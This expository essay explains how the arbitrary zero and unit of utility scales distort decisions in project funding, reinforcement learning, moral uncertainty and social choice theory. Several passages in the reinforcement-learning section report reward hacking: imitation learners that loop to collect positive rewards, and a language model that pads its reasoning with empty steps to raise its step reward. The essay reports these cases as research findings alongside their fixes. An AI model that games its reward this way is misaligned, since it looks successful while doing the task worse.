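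We could use evidence about her beliefs to decide between the two descriptions. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* treats confidence as a psychological fact that we can't reduce to preferences. On that view, if she is equally confident of rain and sun, the first description is right and the second is wrong, even though both imply the same choices.

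## Which mistakes about zeros, ratios and scale lead to wrong decisions?

If the truth of a claim depends on where we put the zero of a utility scale, so does any decision based on it. Relying on such a claim is an easy mistake to miss because the arithmetic is correct. Analysts have made this mistake when choosing which projects to fund, and engineers when training AI systems.

### Dividing utility by cost

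An organisation that can't afford all its projects might rank them by utility per pound. Suppose one project has utility 10 and costs £2, and another has utility 12 and costs £3. The first yields 5 per pound and the second yields 4, so the first seems better value. But if we subtract 9 from both utilities, they become 1 and 3. The first project now yields 0.5 per pound and the second yields 1.

The calculation leaves out what happens if the organisation does neither project. If that has utility z, the two projects gain 10 − z and 12 − z, so we should compare (10 − z)/2 with (12 − z)/3. The first is higher whenever z is below 6. Subtracting 9 from every utility also subtracts 9 from z, so the gains stay the same. Dividing utility by cost gives the right ranking if doing neither project already has utility zero, as it often does when people talk about a project's "benefit".

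Clemen and Smith (2009), in *On the Choice of Baselines in Multiattribute Portfolio Analysis*, show how easily analysts set the zero somewhere else. They describe a fictional consulting firm with eight possible software projects and 2,500 days of programmers' time. The firm scores each project on financial contribution, risk and fit with the rest of the business. On each criterion the worst project gets 0 and the best gets 1, and a project's overall score is the weighted average. Projects B, C, D, E and H together give the highest total score.

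Clemen and Smith then value the same projects in dollars, keeping the same trade-offs between criteria. Each project's dollar value is $1,825,000 times its score, minus $470,000. This positive affine transformation doesn't change the ranking of individual projects, but the best set of projects is now A, B, C and D.

| | Score | Gain over doing nothing | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.617 | 0.360 | 800 |
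| E and H together | 0.660 | 0.144 | 750 |

Doing nothing earns no money and carries no risk, so its score is about 0.258. The total for E and H includes that amount twice, while the score for A includes it once. The first analysis scored doing nothing as 0, which amounts to assuming that turning down a project would lose the firm $13,750 and expose it to the highest category of risk.

Clemen and Smith found the same assumption in published work. In a method for hospital budgets, rejecting a proposal implicitly cost $150,000. In a study of a telecommunications company, it led to "large losses". A study for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, rated projects partly on whether they would finish on time. It gave the lowest rating to not doing a project, even though, as Clemen and Smith point out, doing nothing carries no risk of delay.

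Morton's *Measurement issues in the evaluation of projects in a project portfolio* (2015) gives an example in which the decision depends on a project that nobody would choose. A medical institute has £200,000. Project a costs the full amount, would save 6,000 lives and has excellent scientific impact. Projects b and c each cost £100,000, would save 4,000 lives and have good scientific impact. The worst project, d, would save 3,000 lives. If we score d at 0 and a at 1 for lives saved, b and c get 1/3 each. Their combined score of 2/3 is lower than a's, although together they would save 2,000 more lives. Since the two choices tie on scientific impact, this scoring favours a.

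Now we add a project e that would save 1,000 lives. Project e becomes the new zero, and b and c rise to 3/5 each. Their total is 6/5, so together they beat a.

The comparison between a and the pair fails the zero-sum test because its weights, 1, −1 and −1, add up to −1. It passes if each side also includes the value of whatever happens in place of each project it rejects. The side for a then counts a and whatever replaces b and c, while the side for the pair counts b, c and whatever replaces a. Each side has three terms, so the weights add up to zero. Morton proves that comparing plain sums of the chosen projects' scores is meaningful only on a ratio scale, whereas comparing sums that include the replacements is meaningful on an interval scale.

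The repair works for sums but not necessarily for other formulas. In another of Morton's examples, a team needs a mathematician and a programmer, and can replace only one of them. A new mathematician would raise that role's score from 30 to 48, and a new programmer would raise the other's from 40 to 60. If we multiply the two scores, hiring the mathematician gives 48 × 40 = 1,920 and hiring the programmer gives 30 × 60 = 1,800. Adding 100 to every score changes the products to 20,720 and 20,800, so hiring the programmer now gives the higher product.

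We also need to estimate the value of doing nothing, which may be hard if the criteria are as vague as "fit". *Baseline value specification and sensitivity analysis in multiattribute project portfolio selection* (Liesiö and Punkka, 2014) describes ways to do this when the decision maker can give only partial answers.

### Adding a constant to every step

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. It often receives a reward at every step of an episode, which is one attempt at a task. Suppose one way of doing the task takes two steps with a reward of 3 each, and another takes five steps with a reward of 1 each. The totals are 6 and 5, so the short way is better. If a designer adds 1 to every reward, assuming this is harmless because utility has no fixed zero, the totals become 8 and 10, and the long way becomes better.

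As with years of life, adding a constant to the value of every step can change the order of episodes unless they all have the same length. Adding a constant c once to the value of each whole episode raises every total by c and keeps the order the same. The uniqueness theorem allows this second change because the outcomes the program chooses between are whole episodes.

Another way to see the error is to treat both episodes as five steps long, so the short one has rewards of 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0. Adding 1 to only the first two rewards shifts only part of the scale. Adding 1 to all five gives a total of 11, which still exceeds the other episode's 10.

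Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in programs that learn by imitating an expert. In GAIL, the method they examined, one component estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the learner gets a higher reward for a higher D. Two common reward formulas are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both increase with D, so they rank single actions in the same way. But once an episode ends, every later reward is implicitly 0, so the first formula favours continuing the episode and the second favours ending it.

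The simplest example has two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The first formula gives these moves rewards of about 0.3 and 0.477, and gives going back from state 2 to state 1 a reward close to 0. A learner that goes back once before finishing collects the 0.3 twice. Even with later rewards discounted by 1% per step, its total is about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly.

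Later experiments in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) showed both kinds of failure. Programs with positive rewards failed every task and always ran until the time limit. Negative rewards worked well when the only way to end an episode was to complete the task. When episodes could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter episodes and fewer successes.

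This also makes it hard to tell whether a program has learned anything. According to the documentation of `imitation`, a software library for this kind of training, a program can solve some common test tasks by learning only whether rewards are positive or negative. In one of them, the episode ends when a pole falls over, so any positive reward per step is enough to teach the program to keep the pole up. GAIL can reach a third of the expert's performance without seeing the expert. The library therefore blocks training such programs on episodes of varying length by default. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the bias with two tasks that are identical except that every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other. A program that always prefers to stop early does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1.

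Kostrikov and colleagues fix the method by having the program learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of assuming that reward is 0.

Language models can run into the same problem when they get a reward for each step of their reasoning. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems. They rewarded it for correct final answers and for each step, which a second model scored for correctness. Useless steps got low but positive scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20, so the model learned to add more and more of them, until some steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. It solved fewer problems than a model that got no rewards for steps.

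One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from every step's score and replaces any positive result with 0, so extra steps cannot raise the total. Another uses the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps. The middle scores cancel in the sum, so the total doesn't grow with the number of steps. Both remedies stabilised training.

Subtracting the wrong amount can cause the opposite problem. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a training run that compared each step's reward with an average from other answers to the same question. The comparison penalised answers with more steps, and the model eventually wrote its whole solution as one step.

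### Averaging rival utility functions as written

Suppose we think a chicken's life is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or only a millionth as much. If we average the two possibilities, as we would with any other uncertain quantity, the chicken's value relative to the human's depends on whether we set the value of the human's life or the chicken's life at 1.

| Set at 1 | Average value of a human | Average value of a chicken | Human relative to chicken |
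|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 0.5000005 | About 2 times |
| Chicken | 500,000.5 | 1 | About 500,000 times |

If we could save either one human or a thousand chickens, we should save the chickens according to the first row and the human according to the second. Each possibility has its own utility function, and going from the first row to the second multiplies one of these functions by a million and leaves the other unchanged. This doesn't change how either function ranks the outcomes, but it does change how their average ranks them.

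*Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay by Brian Tomasik on the Reducing Suffering website, compares cases like this to a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whichever you pick, the other seems equally likely to hold twice as much or half as much. That averages to 1.25 times as much, so switching always seems better.

In Tomasik's version, we can spare either one human or two elephants from pain. Either all three count equally, or each counts in proportion to brain size, and he supposes for simplicity that an elephant's brain is a quarter the size of a human's. Helping the elephants is then either twice or half as good as helping the human, which averages to 1.25 times as good. But helping the human is also either half or twice as good as helping the elephants, so that average is 1.25 too.

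Tomasik argues that we can avoid contradictory answers if our uncertainty is only about facts. Suppose we value a certain kind of brain activity, and we know that a human has 1 unit of it. If two elephants are equally likely to have 0.5 or 2 units between them, their expected total is 1.25 units and we should favour them. We can't get the opposite answer by fixing the elephants' total at 1 instead, because one utility function applies to both possibilities and its unit stays the same.

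Suppose we are unsure which of two utility functions to use, and nothing connects their units. Two elephants are worth 0.5 under the first and 2 under the second, while a human is worth 1 under both. The elephants have the higher average, 1.25 compared with 1. Multiplying the first function by 1,000 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it changes the averages to 251 for the elephants and 500.5 for the human, which reverses the ranking.

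This problem can arise even when the views agree on a zero. Tomasik imagines Jim, who has a happy childhood and then dies painfully of cancer at 23. On one moral view, his life contains ten times as much happiness as suffering, say +10 and −1. On another, it contains ten times as much suffering as happiness. If we write the second view's figures as +10 and −100, the average of the two views' totals for Jim's life is −40.5. If we write them as +0.1 and −1, the average is +4.05.

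The problem also arises outside morality. Tomasik quotes an example from AlexMennen about a person who prefers C to B and B to A. She is unsure whether the gain from A to C is 2 or 10 times the gain from A to B, and gives the two possibilities equal weight. She can have B for certain or take a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A's utility is set to 0 and B's to 1, the gamble averages 1.2, so she should take it. If A's utility is set to 0 and C's to 1, B averages 0.3 and the gamble 0.2, so she should choose B.

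Such an average is meaningful only if we state an exchange rate between the utility functions. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, a forum post, proposes basing it on what we experience directly. We know what a human's pain is like, so we can hold its value fixed and treat the relative value of a chicken's pain as uncertain. This selects the first row of the table, where a chicken is worth half as much as a human.

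That answer depends heavily on whichever view values chickens most. Even a 1% chance that chickens count equally would make a chicken worth about a hundredth of a human. A chicken that reasoned the same way would hold the value of its own pain fixed and arrive at the second row.

We could also ask how much money someone would pay to save each animal if one view were true, and how much if the other were. This gives a definite exchange rate, but only by assuming that a dollar matters equally on both views.

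Another option is to give each view the same distance between its best and worst outcomes. In the elephant case, the worst outcome is that all three get hurt and the best is that none do. Helping the elephants covers 2/3 of that distance if all three count equally and 1/3 if brain size matters. Helping the human covers 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so the two choices tie. Tomasik doesn't accept this rule in general. If we were unsure whether to care about all animals or only about ourselves, the rule would probably lead us to be selfish, because one person can improve her own life by a much larger fraction than she can improve the lives of all animals.

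Tomasik prefers bargaining to averaging. He imagines a parliament in which each view has a faction, and the factions negotiate how to divide his time and money. Some could go to chickens and some to humans.

Averaging estimates of animals' importance doesn't always involve this mistake. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has combined several theories to estimate how much welfare different animals are capable of. *the moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights*, another forum post, agrees with Tomasik that some kinds of averaging are inappropriate but argues that his objection doesn't apply to this project. By Tomasik's own distinction, that depends on whether the theories are competing estimates of one quantity or competing views about which quantity to value.

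### Treating zero as neutral

The rule "accept any offer with positive expected utility" depends on where we put the zero of the utility scale, which is arbitrary. Suppose a job offer has expected utility 5, so someone following the rule accepts it. If we subtract 6 from every utility, the offer has expected utility −1 and she refuses it, though her preferences haven't changed. She should instead compare the offer with refusing. If refusing has expected utility 7 on the original scale, she should refuse, and if it has 4, she should accept. Subtracting 6 changes these figures to 1 and −2, and comparing them with −1 gives the same answers.

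The rule is correct if the numbers are gains over refusing. People who talk about positive and negative utility often mean such gains. Arbital, for example, says that an agent wants a gain of +10 twice as much as a gain of +5, where both are "relative to some baseline alternative". With that baseline, the claim is about a ratio of utility differences, so it holds on every scale. Similarly, an investor who accepts projects with a positive expected profit has set the zero at not investing.

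Even then, the threshold works only if accepting one offer doesn't rule out another. Suppose two jobs are worth +3 and +8 compared with staying put. Both are above zero, but she can take only one, so she needs to compare the first job with the second.

Morton sets two conditions for a neutral zero when we are choosing projects. If every project has a benefit of zero, doing all of them must be as good as doing none. If we do none of them, it must not matter how large their benefits would have been. He proves that if a ranking satisfies both conditions, we cannot move each project's zero freely unless we are indifferent between all levels of benefit. Anyone who uses zero as a threshold therefore cannot move it freely.

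*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter 2016) shows that the position of zero on the reward scale can determine whether an agent avoids death or seeks it. The paper studies a theoretical agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its total future reward, with later rewards discounted. When the agent dies, it stops receiving rewards, so death contributes 0 to the total even though nobody chose that value. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it, provided that some other action has a value above 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the range to −1 to 0, but death still contributes 0. If all the agent's rewards are then negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available.

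Subtracting 1 from the reward for each step of life, for instance, changes a life's reward from 0.8 per step to −0.2. That life is no worse than before compared with other lives, but it is now worse than death. Martin and colleagues note that shifting the rewards normally has no effect on such an agent, because the rewards never stop and every course of action loses the same amount. For the shift to have no effect here, we would also have to subtract 1 from the reward for every step after death.

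### Comparing "utils" between people

Gains in utility can't be compared between people when the size of the unit is arbitrary for each person. Writers often call this unit a "util", which makes it sound like a gram or a dollar. Suppose Ann and Ben both want the last ticket to a concert. Ann's utility is 10 if she goes and 4 if she stays at home, and Ben's is 3 and 1. Ann would gain 6 utils and Ben 2. The numbers 30 and 10 would represent Ben's preferences equally well, but they would make his gain 20, which is larger than Ann's.

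We measured gains relative to staying at home, so the choice of zero doesn't affect them. Each person's gain still depends on an arbitrary unit, and a "util" isn't the same unit for both people. Tomasik regards this as a version of the two-envelopes problem, with two people in place of two moral views.

Naming a unit for each person makes the numbers meaningful, but it doesn't settle who should get the ticket. Suppose the concert is worth three times as much as a dinner out to Ann, but only half as much as one to Ben. Both facts are true on every scale. But Ben may value dinners so much that half a dinner is worth more to him than three dinners are to Ann. Concluding that Ann gains more requires assuming that a dinner is worth about the same to both of them, and that assumption should be stated.

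A large number of utils can be informative about a single person. Arbital remarks that if someone's ordinary gains are around 1, a gain of 1,000,000 is far more startling than a gain of a million dollars. Her ordinary gains serve as the unit, so she should give up one of them for any chance of the huge gain that is better than one in a million. (The explainer accidentally swaps the two gains when it describes this trade.) If she refuses, she doesn't want the larger gain a million times as much. Ben can't use her figure to decide whether her gain is larger than his, even if he has measured all his own gains just as carefully.

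## Which rules for combining people's utilities need which comparisons?

Alice and Bob share a garden and can plant either roses or vegetables. Alice has utility 1 for roses and 0 for vegetables, and Bob has 0 for roses and 2 for vegetables. The sum of their utilities is 1 for roses and 2 for vegetables, so vegetables win. But the numbers 3 and 0 represent Alice's preferences just as well as 1 and 0, and with those numbers roses win by 3 to 2.

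Instead of adding utilities, a rule called maximin chooses the option whose worst-off person is best off. A third rule, from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies two people's gains over a fallback, which is what happens if they don't agree. Suppose the fallback is a bare garden, which has utility −1 for both Alice and Bob. Roses then give Alice a gain of 2 and Bob a gain of 1, so the product is 2. Vegetables give gains of 1 and 3, so the product is 3.

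| Change to the numbers | Roses (Alice, Bob) | Vegetables (Alice, Bob) | Sum | Worst off | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | Vegetables, 2 to 1 | Tie at 0 | Vegetables, 3 to 2 |
| Triple Alice's | 3, 0 | 0, 2 | Roses, 3 to 2 | Tie at 0 | Vegetables, 9 to 6 |
| Add 1 to Bob's | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | Vegetables, 3 to 2 | Roses, 1 to 0 | Vegetables, 3 to 2 |
| Add 1 to Alice's | 2, 0 | 1, 2 | Vegetables, 3 to 2 | Vegetables, 1 to 0 | Vegetables, 3 to 2 |

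All four rows describe the same two people. Tripling Alice's utilities reverses the ranking by sum. Moving from the third row to the fourth shifts each person's zero and reverses the maximin ranking. The product of gains is highest for vegetables in every row.

### Which changes of scale are admissible?

How much we can compare Alice's utility with Bob's depends on which changes to their utility numbers preserve the facts. In the table below, u is Alice's utility function, v is Bob's, a and c are positive, and f is any increasing function.

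| Case | Alice's u becomes | Bob's v becomes | What we can compare between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units and zeros | au + b | cv + d | Nothing |
| Common unit, separate zeros | au + b | av + d | Gains and losses |
| Common unit and zero | au + b | av + b | Gains, losses and levels |
| Common order | f(u) | f(v) | Levels |

The second case is unit comparability, and the last is level comparability without a common unit. In the third case, the common zero is still arbitrary, but we have to move it for both people at once, as when we convert every thermometer in a building from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

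We could compare people's gains without being able to compare how well off they are. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, gives the example of someone who wants to keep his job more than another person wants chocolate ice cream instead of vanilla. This compares the strength of two preferences and doesn't imply that either person is better off. Psychologists have run experiments with the same structure, in which people match the gap in loudness between two sounds with the gap in brightness between two lights, without having to say whether a sound is louder than a light is bright.

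Level comparisons add a lot of information to separate rankings. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, liken separate rankings to disconnected contour maps, each of which shows only which way is uphill. Suppose Alice and Bob each rank three options, with no ties. Each can rank them in 6 ways, which makes 36 combinations. If we can also compare levels between people, we can put all six positions (Alice with each option and Bob with each option) in a single order, and there are 720 possible orders.

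### Matching the rules to the cases

The zero-sum test extends to several people. Roses have the higher sum if

u(roses) − u(vegetables) + v(roses) − v(vegetables) > 0.

Alice's weights are 1 and −1, which add up to zero, and so are Bob's. We can therefore move either person's zero without affecting the comparison. The units don't cancel, because the left side is Alice's gain minus Bob's loss, and we could make either one as large as we liked by changing that person's unit. The sum needs a common unit but not a common zero. (This assumes that the same people exist whichever option we choose. Otherwise it needs a zero too, as we saw with the neutral level.)

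Maximin requires us to decide whether Alice is worse off than Bob, as in u(roses) < v(roses). In this comparison, Alice's utility has weight 1 and Bob's has weight −1. The weights sum to zero across the two people but not for each person, so adding the same constant to both functions doesn't change the result, while adding it to only one may. Maximin doesn't need a unit, since applying the same increasing function to everyone's utilities doesn't change who is worst off.

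The product of gains needs neither comparison. Subtracting the utility of the fallback cancels each person's zero, and changing a person's units multiplies every option's product by the same positive number. But the rule needs a definite fallback, and it applies only to options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback. If Bob disliked bare ground more, at −4, his gains would be 4 and 6. Roses would then win by 8 to 6, although neither person's utilities for roses and vegetables had changed.

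If we can compare gains but not levels, the sum is almost the only rule available. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that no other rule meets three conditions:

- An option is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody (the strong Pareto principle).
- Swapping two people's utilities makes no difference (anonymity).
- The ranking doesn't change when we shift each person's zero separately or change everyone's unit by the same factor.

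The two-person case shows why. By anonymity, utilities of 3 for Alice and 0 for Bob are as good as 0 for Alice and 3 for Bob. If we add 10 to Bob's utility in both options, 3 for Alice and 10 for Bob must be as good as 0 for Alice and 13 for Bob. So taking 3 units from Alice and giving them to Bob makes no difference, even though Bob's number was already higher. The same argument works for any starting point and any transfer, so options with equal totals are equally good. If the totals differ, the Pareto principle favours the option with the higher total.

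Nebel doubts that this is much of an argument for utilitarianism. If the zeros are separate, Alice's 3 and Bob's 3 aren't the same level of welfare, so there are no levels to swap. We could instead require that equal gains count equally, no matter who gets them. He proves that this requirement and the Pareto principle imply the sum without any condition about changes of scale. But someone who rejects utilitarianism is unlikely to grant that equal gains always count equally.

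### Why Arrow's impossibility survives

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn people's rankings of options into a single social ranking. He wanted it to work for every possible combination of rankings, and to put one option above another whenever everyone does. The social order of two options had to depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. There could also be no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail. Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions if there are at least three options.

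In 1970, the economist Amartya Sen generalized Arrow's framework by starting from utility functions instead of rankings. He showed that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if each person has a separate interval scale, even though utilities contain more information than rankings.

Independence lets a rule use only each person's utilities for the two options being compared. For roses and vegetables, Alice's are 1 and 0. A positive affine transformation can turn these into any other two numbers in the same order, such as 1,000 and 7. A rule that must give the same ranking after every such change can use only the order of Alice's two numbers, and likewise for Bob's. Arrow's theorem then applies, so there must be a dictator.

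An interval scale adds ratios of utility differences to a ranking. With only two options, each person has only one utility difference, so there is no ratio to compute. The product of gains avoids Arrow's result by violating independence, since its ranking of roses and vegetables depends on how much Alice and Bob dislike bare ground. Relative utilitarianism, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, violates independence in a similar way.

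If each person's utility is measured on a separate scale, the only rules that satisfy independence and the strong Pareto principle are what Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, calls serial dictatorships. One person's preferences decide, a second person's decide when the first is indifferent, and so on down the list. If the scales share a common unit, ranking options by the sum of utilities meets all of Arrow's conditions. The ranking of two options then depends only on people's utilities for those two, and nobody has a veto.

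### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 John Harsanyi derived a sum without first assuming any comparison between people. He considered an observer who ranks gambles on behalf of society. Suppose that Alice, Bob and the observer all obey the expected-utility axioms, and that the observer is indifferent between two gambles whenever Alice and Bob both are. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem states that the observer's utility function must then be

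W = s·u + t·v + k,

where u is Alice's utility function, v is Bob's, and s, t and k are constants. If we also assume the strong Pareto principle, we can choose positive weights s and t.

W can depend only on Alice's and Bob's utilities, because the observer is indifferent whenever both of them are. If a coin toss decides between two gambles, Alice's expected utility is the average of her utilities for the two gambles, and the same is true for Bob and the observer. So averaging the inputs to W also averages its output. This holds for mixtures in any proportion, which is possible only if W is a weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant.

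The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Roses are worth s + k to the observer and vegetables are worth 2t + k, so she prefers roses exactly when s is more than twice t. An observer with weights s = 1 and t = 1 plants vegetables, and one with s = 3 and t = 1 plants roses. Both satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions.

If we triple Alice's utilities and divide her weight by 3, we still describe the first observer, who still plants vegetables. The theorem therefore holds on every scale, but the weights have no meaning apart from the units. "Alice and Bob get equal weight" describes a definite observer only after we have chosen a common unit. If we knew the observer's preferences, we could work out the weights. For instance, an observer who is indifferent between roses and vegetables must give Alice twice Bob's weight on the original scales. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know what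 the observer *should* prefer.

Another objection is to the assumption that the observer obeys the independence axiom for gambles. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two people have equal claims to something they can't share, tossing a coin for it is fairer than giving it to one of them. A weighted sum can never rank the coin toss above both outcomes, because the toss's value is the average of theirs. Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that being treated fairly is part of the outcome, but then they have to include it in people's utilities.

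### Is it a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi considered his theorem an argument for utilitarianism. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi's observer adds up numbers that represent preferences over gambles. These numbers may differ from welfare, as they did for Dyer and Sarin's agents.

Suppose Alice and Bob are both cautious, and each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. One option gives Alice welfare 100 and Bob 0, and the other gives each of them 36. Total welfare is 100 for the first and 72 for the second, so a utilitarian chooses the first. Total utility is 10 for the first and 12 for the second, so an observer who weights their utilities equally chooses the second. She satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, but in effect she gives extra importance to the welfare of the worse off.

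Weymark also pointed out in 2005 that even adding utilities is a choice of representation. On the exponential scale described earlier, where 2ᵘ replaces u, an observer who weights everyone equally ranks options by multiplying people's numbers instead of adding them. Roses score 2 × 1 = 2 and vegetables score 1 × 4 = 4, so the ranking hasn't changed. Weymark concluded that Harsanyi hadn't justified a utilitarian way of combining welfare. Nebel concludes nearly the opposite, that utilitarians don't need to insist on adding. On his view, utilitarianism is about how people's welfare combines, and addition is one way to represent this with numbers.

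In 2017, the philosopher Hilary Greaves defended Harsanyi by arguing that the objection assumes "amount of welfare" already has a precise meaning. In our example, Sen and Weymark's objection requires that going from 36 to 100 is in fact a bigger improvement than going from 0 to 36. If ordinary talk about welfare leaves this open, there is no independent quantity that Harsanyi failed to add up. We can make the term precise by measuring welfare with the utilities that represent preferences over gambles, and the theorem then gives a sum of welfare.

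The strength of this reply depends on whether people's comparisons of improvements have definite answers. Dyer and Smith's doctor, who rated four cities, seemed to find such comparisons easy. If her ratings satisfy the axioms for differences, Sen and Weymark can cite them as a second scale. Greaves could still ask why that scale measures welfare and the one based on gambles doesn't. Whichever scale measures welfare, the weights for combining different people's utilities are still missing.

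### Does the invariance requirement rule out too much?

We rejected sums of separately scaled utilities because they change when we describe the same people differently. Sen noticed in 1977 that the usual invariance conditions go further. Doubling everyone's numbers could mean that we have halved the unit or that everyone is twice as well off, and the conditions require the same ranking in both cases.

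*Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) describes a reasonable rule that fails for this reason. Suppose we are choosing between two policies that affect two people, we measure welfare by life expectancy, and 25 years is the minimum society finds acceptable. If both people reach 25 years under both policies, we choose the policy with the higher total. Otherwise we choose the policy whose worse-off person has the higher life expectancy.

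| | Policy x | Policy y | Minimum | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 25 | x |
| Lives half as long, in years | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | 25 | y |
| Lives half as long, in half-years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | 50 | y |

In Sen's framework, the ranking depends only on the numbers for each policy, so the first and third rows must have the same answer. The second and third rows must also have the same answer, because they differ only in the unit. This rules out the policy rule, which doesn't give the same answer in all three rows, even though its answer changes only when the lives get shorter and not when the unit changes.

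Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to record the scale along with the numbers and require the ranking to stay the same when both change together, as between the second and third rows. Nebel instead treats welfare as a quantity with a unit, so the minimum is "25 years" rather than "25". This equals 50 half-years, and one rule works for every unit. He objects that Morreau and Weymark need a different rule for each scale. But on their account the rule for one scale determines the others, so the two remedies lead to much the same result.

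Nebel compares such rules to a law of growth. Suppose that trees start 1 metre tall and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for 1 year and another for 2 years, so their average height is 3 metres. Bob grows both of his for 1.75 years, and they reach about 3.4 metres. If each tree grows for four times as long, Ann's average 136 metres and Bob's 128. Multiplying all the times by 4 reverses the order because the law contains a particular duration, the time a tree takes to double. We could equally well write that duration as 12 months, so the reversal doesn't show that the year is a privileged unit of time.

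Requiring the ranking to stay the same whenever everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same number would exclude several serious moral views, even if welfare had a natural zero and a common unit. One is that adding a person makes things worse unless her welfare is above some positive level. If that level is 5, adding someone at 1 is bad, but multiplying everyone's welfare by 10 puts her at 10, which makes adding her good. Another is that inequality depends on absolute gaps. Nebel cites Serge-Christophe Kolm's account of the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with the same percentage rise for everyone. The radicals felt cheated, because labourers on 80 pounds a month got 10 more while executives on 800 got 100 more.

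A third view is prioritarianism, on which a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Nebel shows that it conflicts with the requirement if welfare can be negative and small changes in welfare never make a sudden difference to the ranking. His proof uses four people:

1. For some positive number w, giving one person 1 and another −w is exactly as good as leaving everyone at 0. So (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
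2. Doubling everyone's welfare can't change the ranking, so (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also as good as (0, 0, 0, 0).
3. Prioritarians prefer to spread the same gain and the same loss over more people. So (1, −w, 1, −w) is better than (2, −2w, 0, 0), and therefore better than (0, 0, 0, 0).
4. Prioritarians also ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. By step 1, changing the last two people from 0 and 0 to 1 and −w makes no difference, so (1, −w, 1, −w) is only as good as (1, −w, 0, 0), and therefore only as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). This contradicts step 3.

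Prioritarianism may be wrong, but it would be surprising if the absence of a natural unit of welfare could refute it.

### The best defence of invariance

A defender of invariance can accept that changing the unit is different from changing people's welfare, and still deny that a ranking of options should depend on the difference. Suppose everyone's welfare doubled under every option. All comparisons between people and between options would stay the same. If we can measure welfare only by such comparisons, we couldn't detect the doubling, and a ranking that depended on it might be unknowable. Some philosophers would add that the doubling wouldn't be a real change at all, just as some deny that everything could have had twice its actual mass.

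Life expectancy doesn't test this defence, because we can check years against the seasons and notice that lives have become shorter. It is less clear what we could check welfare against.

Nebel, who sets out this defence in detail, replies that physicists can work out from the known laws of motion that doubling every mass would be undetectable, whereas in ethics we are still trying to find the laws. If it is right to treat people differently once they fall below a decent minimum, we may be able to tell that they have fallen below it by judging what we ought to do. Nebel also argues that we can be confident one policy is better than another before we have measured anyone's welfare, and that a difference can be real even if nobody can detect it.

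Nebel concedes that rules without special levels are simpler, and so preferable when other things are equal. He also rejects some rules that break invariance, such as picking one arbitrary utility function for each person and adding them up. He compares this to ranking objects by their mass in grams plus their height in inches. The defence therefore gives a reason to be suspicious of thresholds but doesn't show that they are meaningless.

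The original sum for Alice and Bob is still unacceptable, because its ranking changes when we triple Alice's utilities, even though her preferences and welfare stay the same. Nebel describes a rule that can add up gains without comparing the two people's welfare. It measures each person's gains against one specified gain for that person, as we did with dinners for Ann and Ben, so tripling Alice's numbers doesn't affect the ranking.

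We could take Alice's gain from bare ground to vegetables as her unit and Bob's gain from bare ground to roses as his. Each of these gains is 1 on that person's original scale, so when we switch from roses to vegetables, Alice loses 1 and Bob gains 2, and vegetables have the higher total. But if we instead take Bob's gain from bare ground to vegetables as his unit, which is 3 on his original scale, he gains only 2/3 from the switch and roses have the higher total. Alice's and Bob's preferences give us no reason to choose one of these units for Bob over the other.

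## Where could a common unit for different people come from?

To add Alice's gains to Bob's, we need an exchange rate between her unit and his, which their separate preferences over gambles don't provide. Economists and philosophers have looked for one in other people's preferences, in the limits of perception, and in changes that affect everyone. Some have tried to do without one.

### Preferences about being someone else

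Suppose Carol can imagine being Alice, with Alice's tastes, in a rose garden, and being Bob, with Bob's tastes, in the same garden. Philosophers call her preferences among such possibilities extended preferences. Carol is a single agent, so if these preferences obey the expected-utility axioms, one utility function represents them, and it measures being Alice and being Bob in the same unit.

We could find Carol's exchange rate by telling her that she will be Alice with probability p and Bob otherwise, and asking which garden she wants. Choosing roses over vegetables adds p times Alice's gain to Carol's expected utility and subtracts (1 − p) times Bob's loss. If she is indifferent when p is 2/3, she counts Bob's loss as twice Alice's gain. On our original scales, Alice gains 1 and Bob loses 2, so Carol's exchange rate is one for one.

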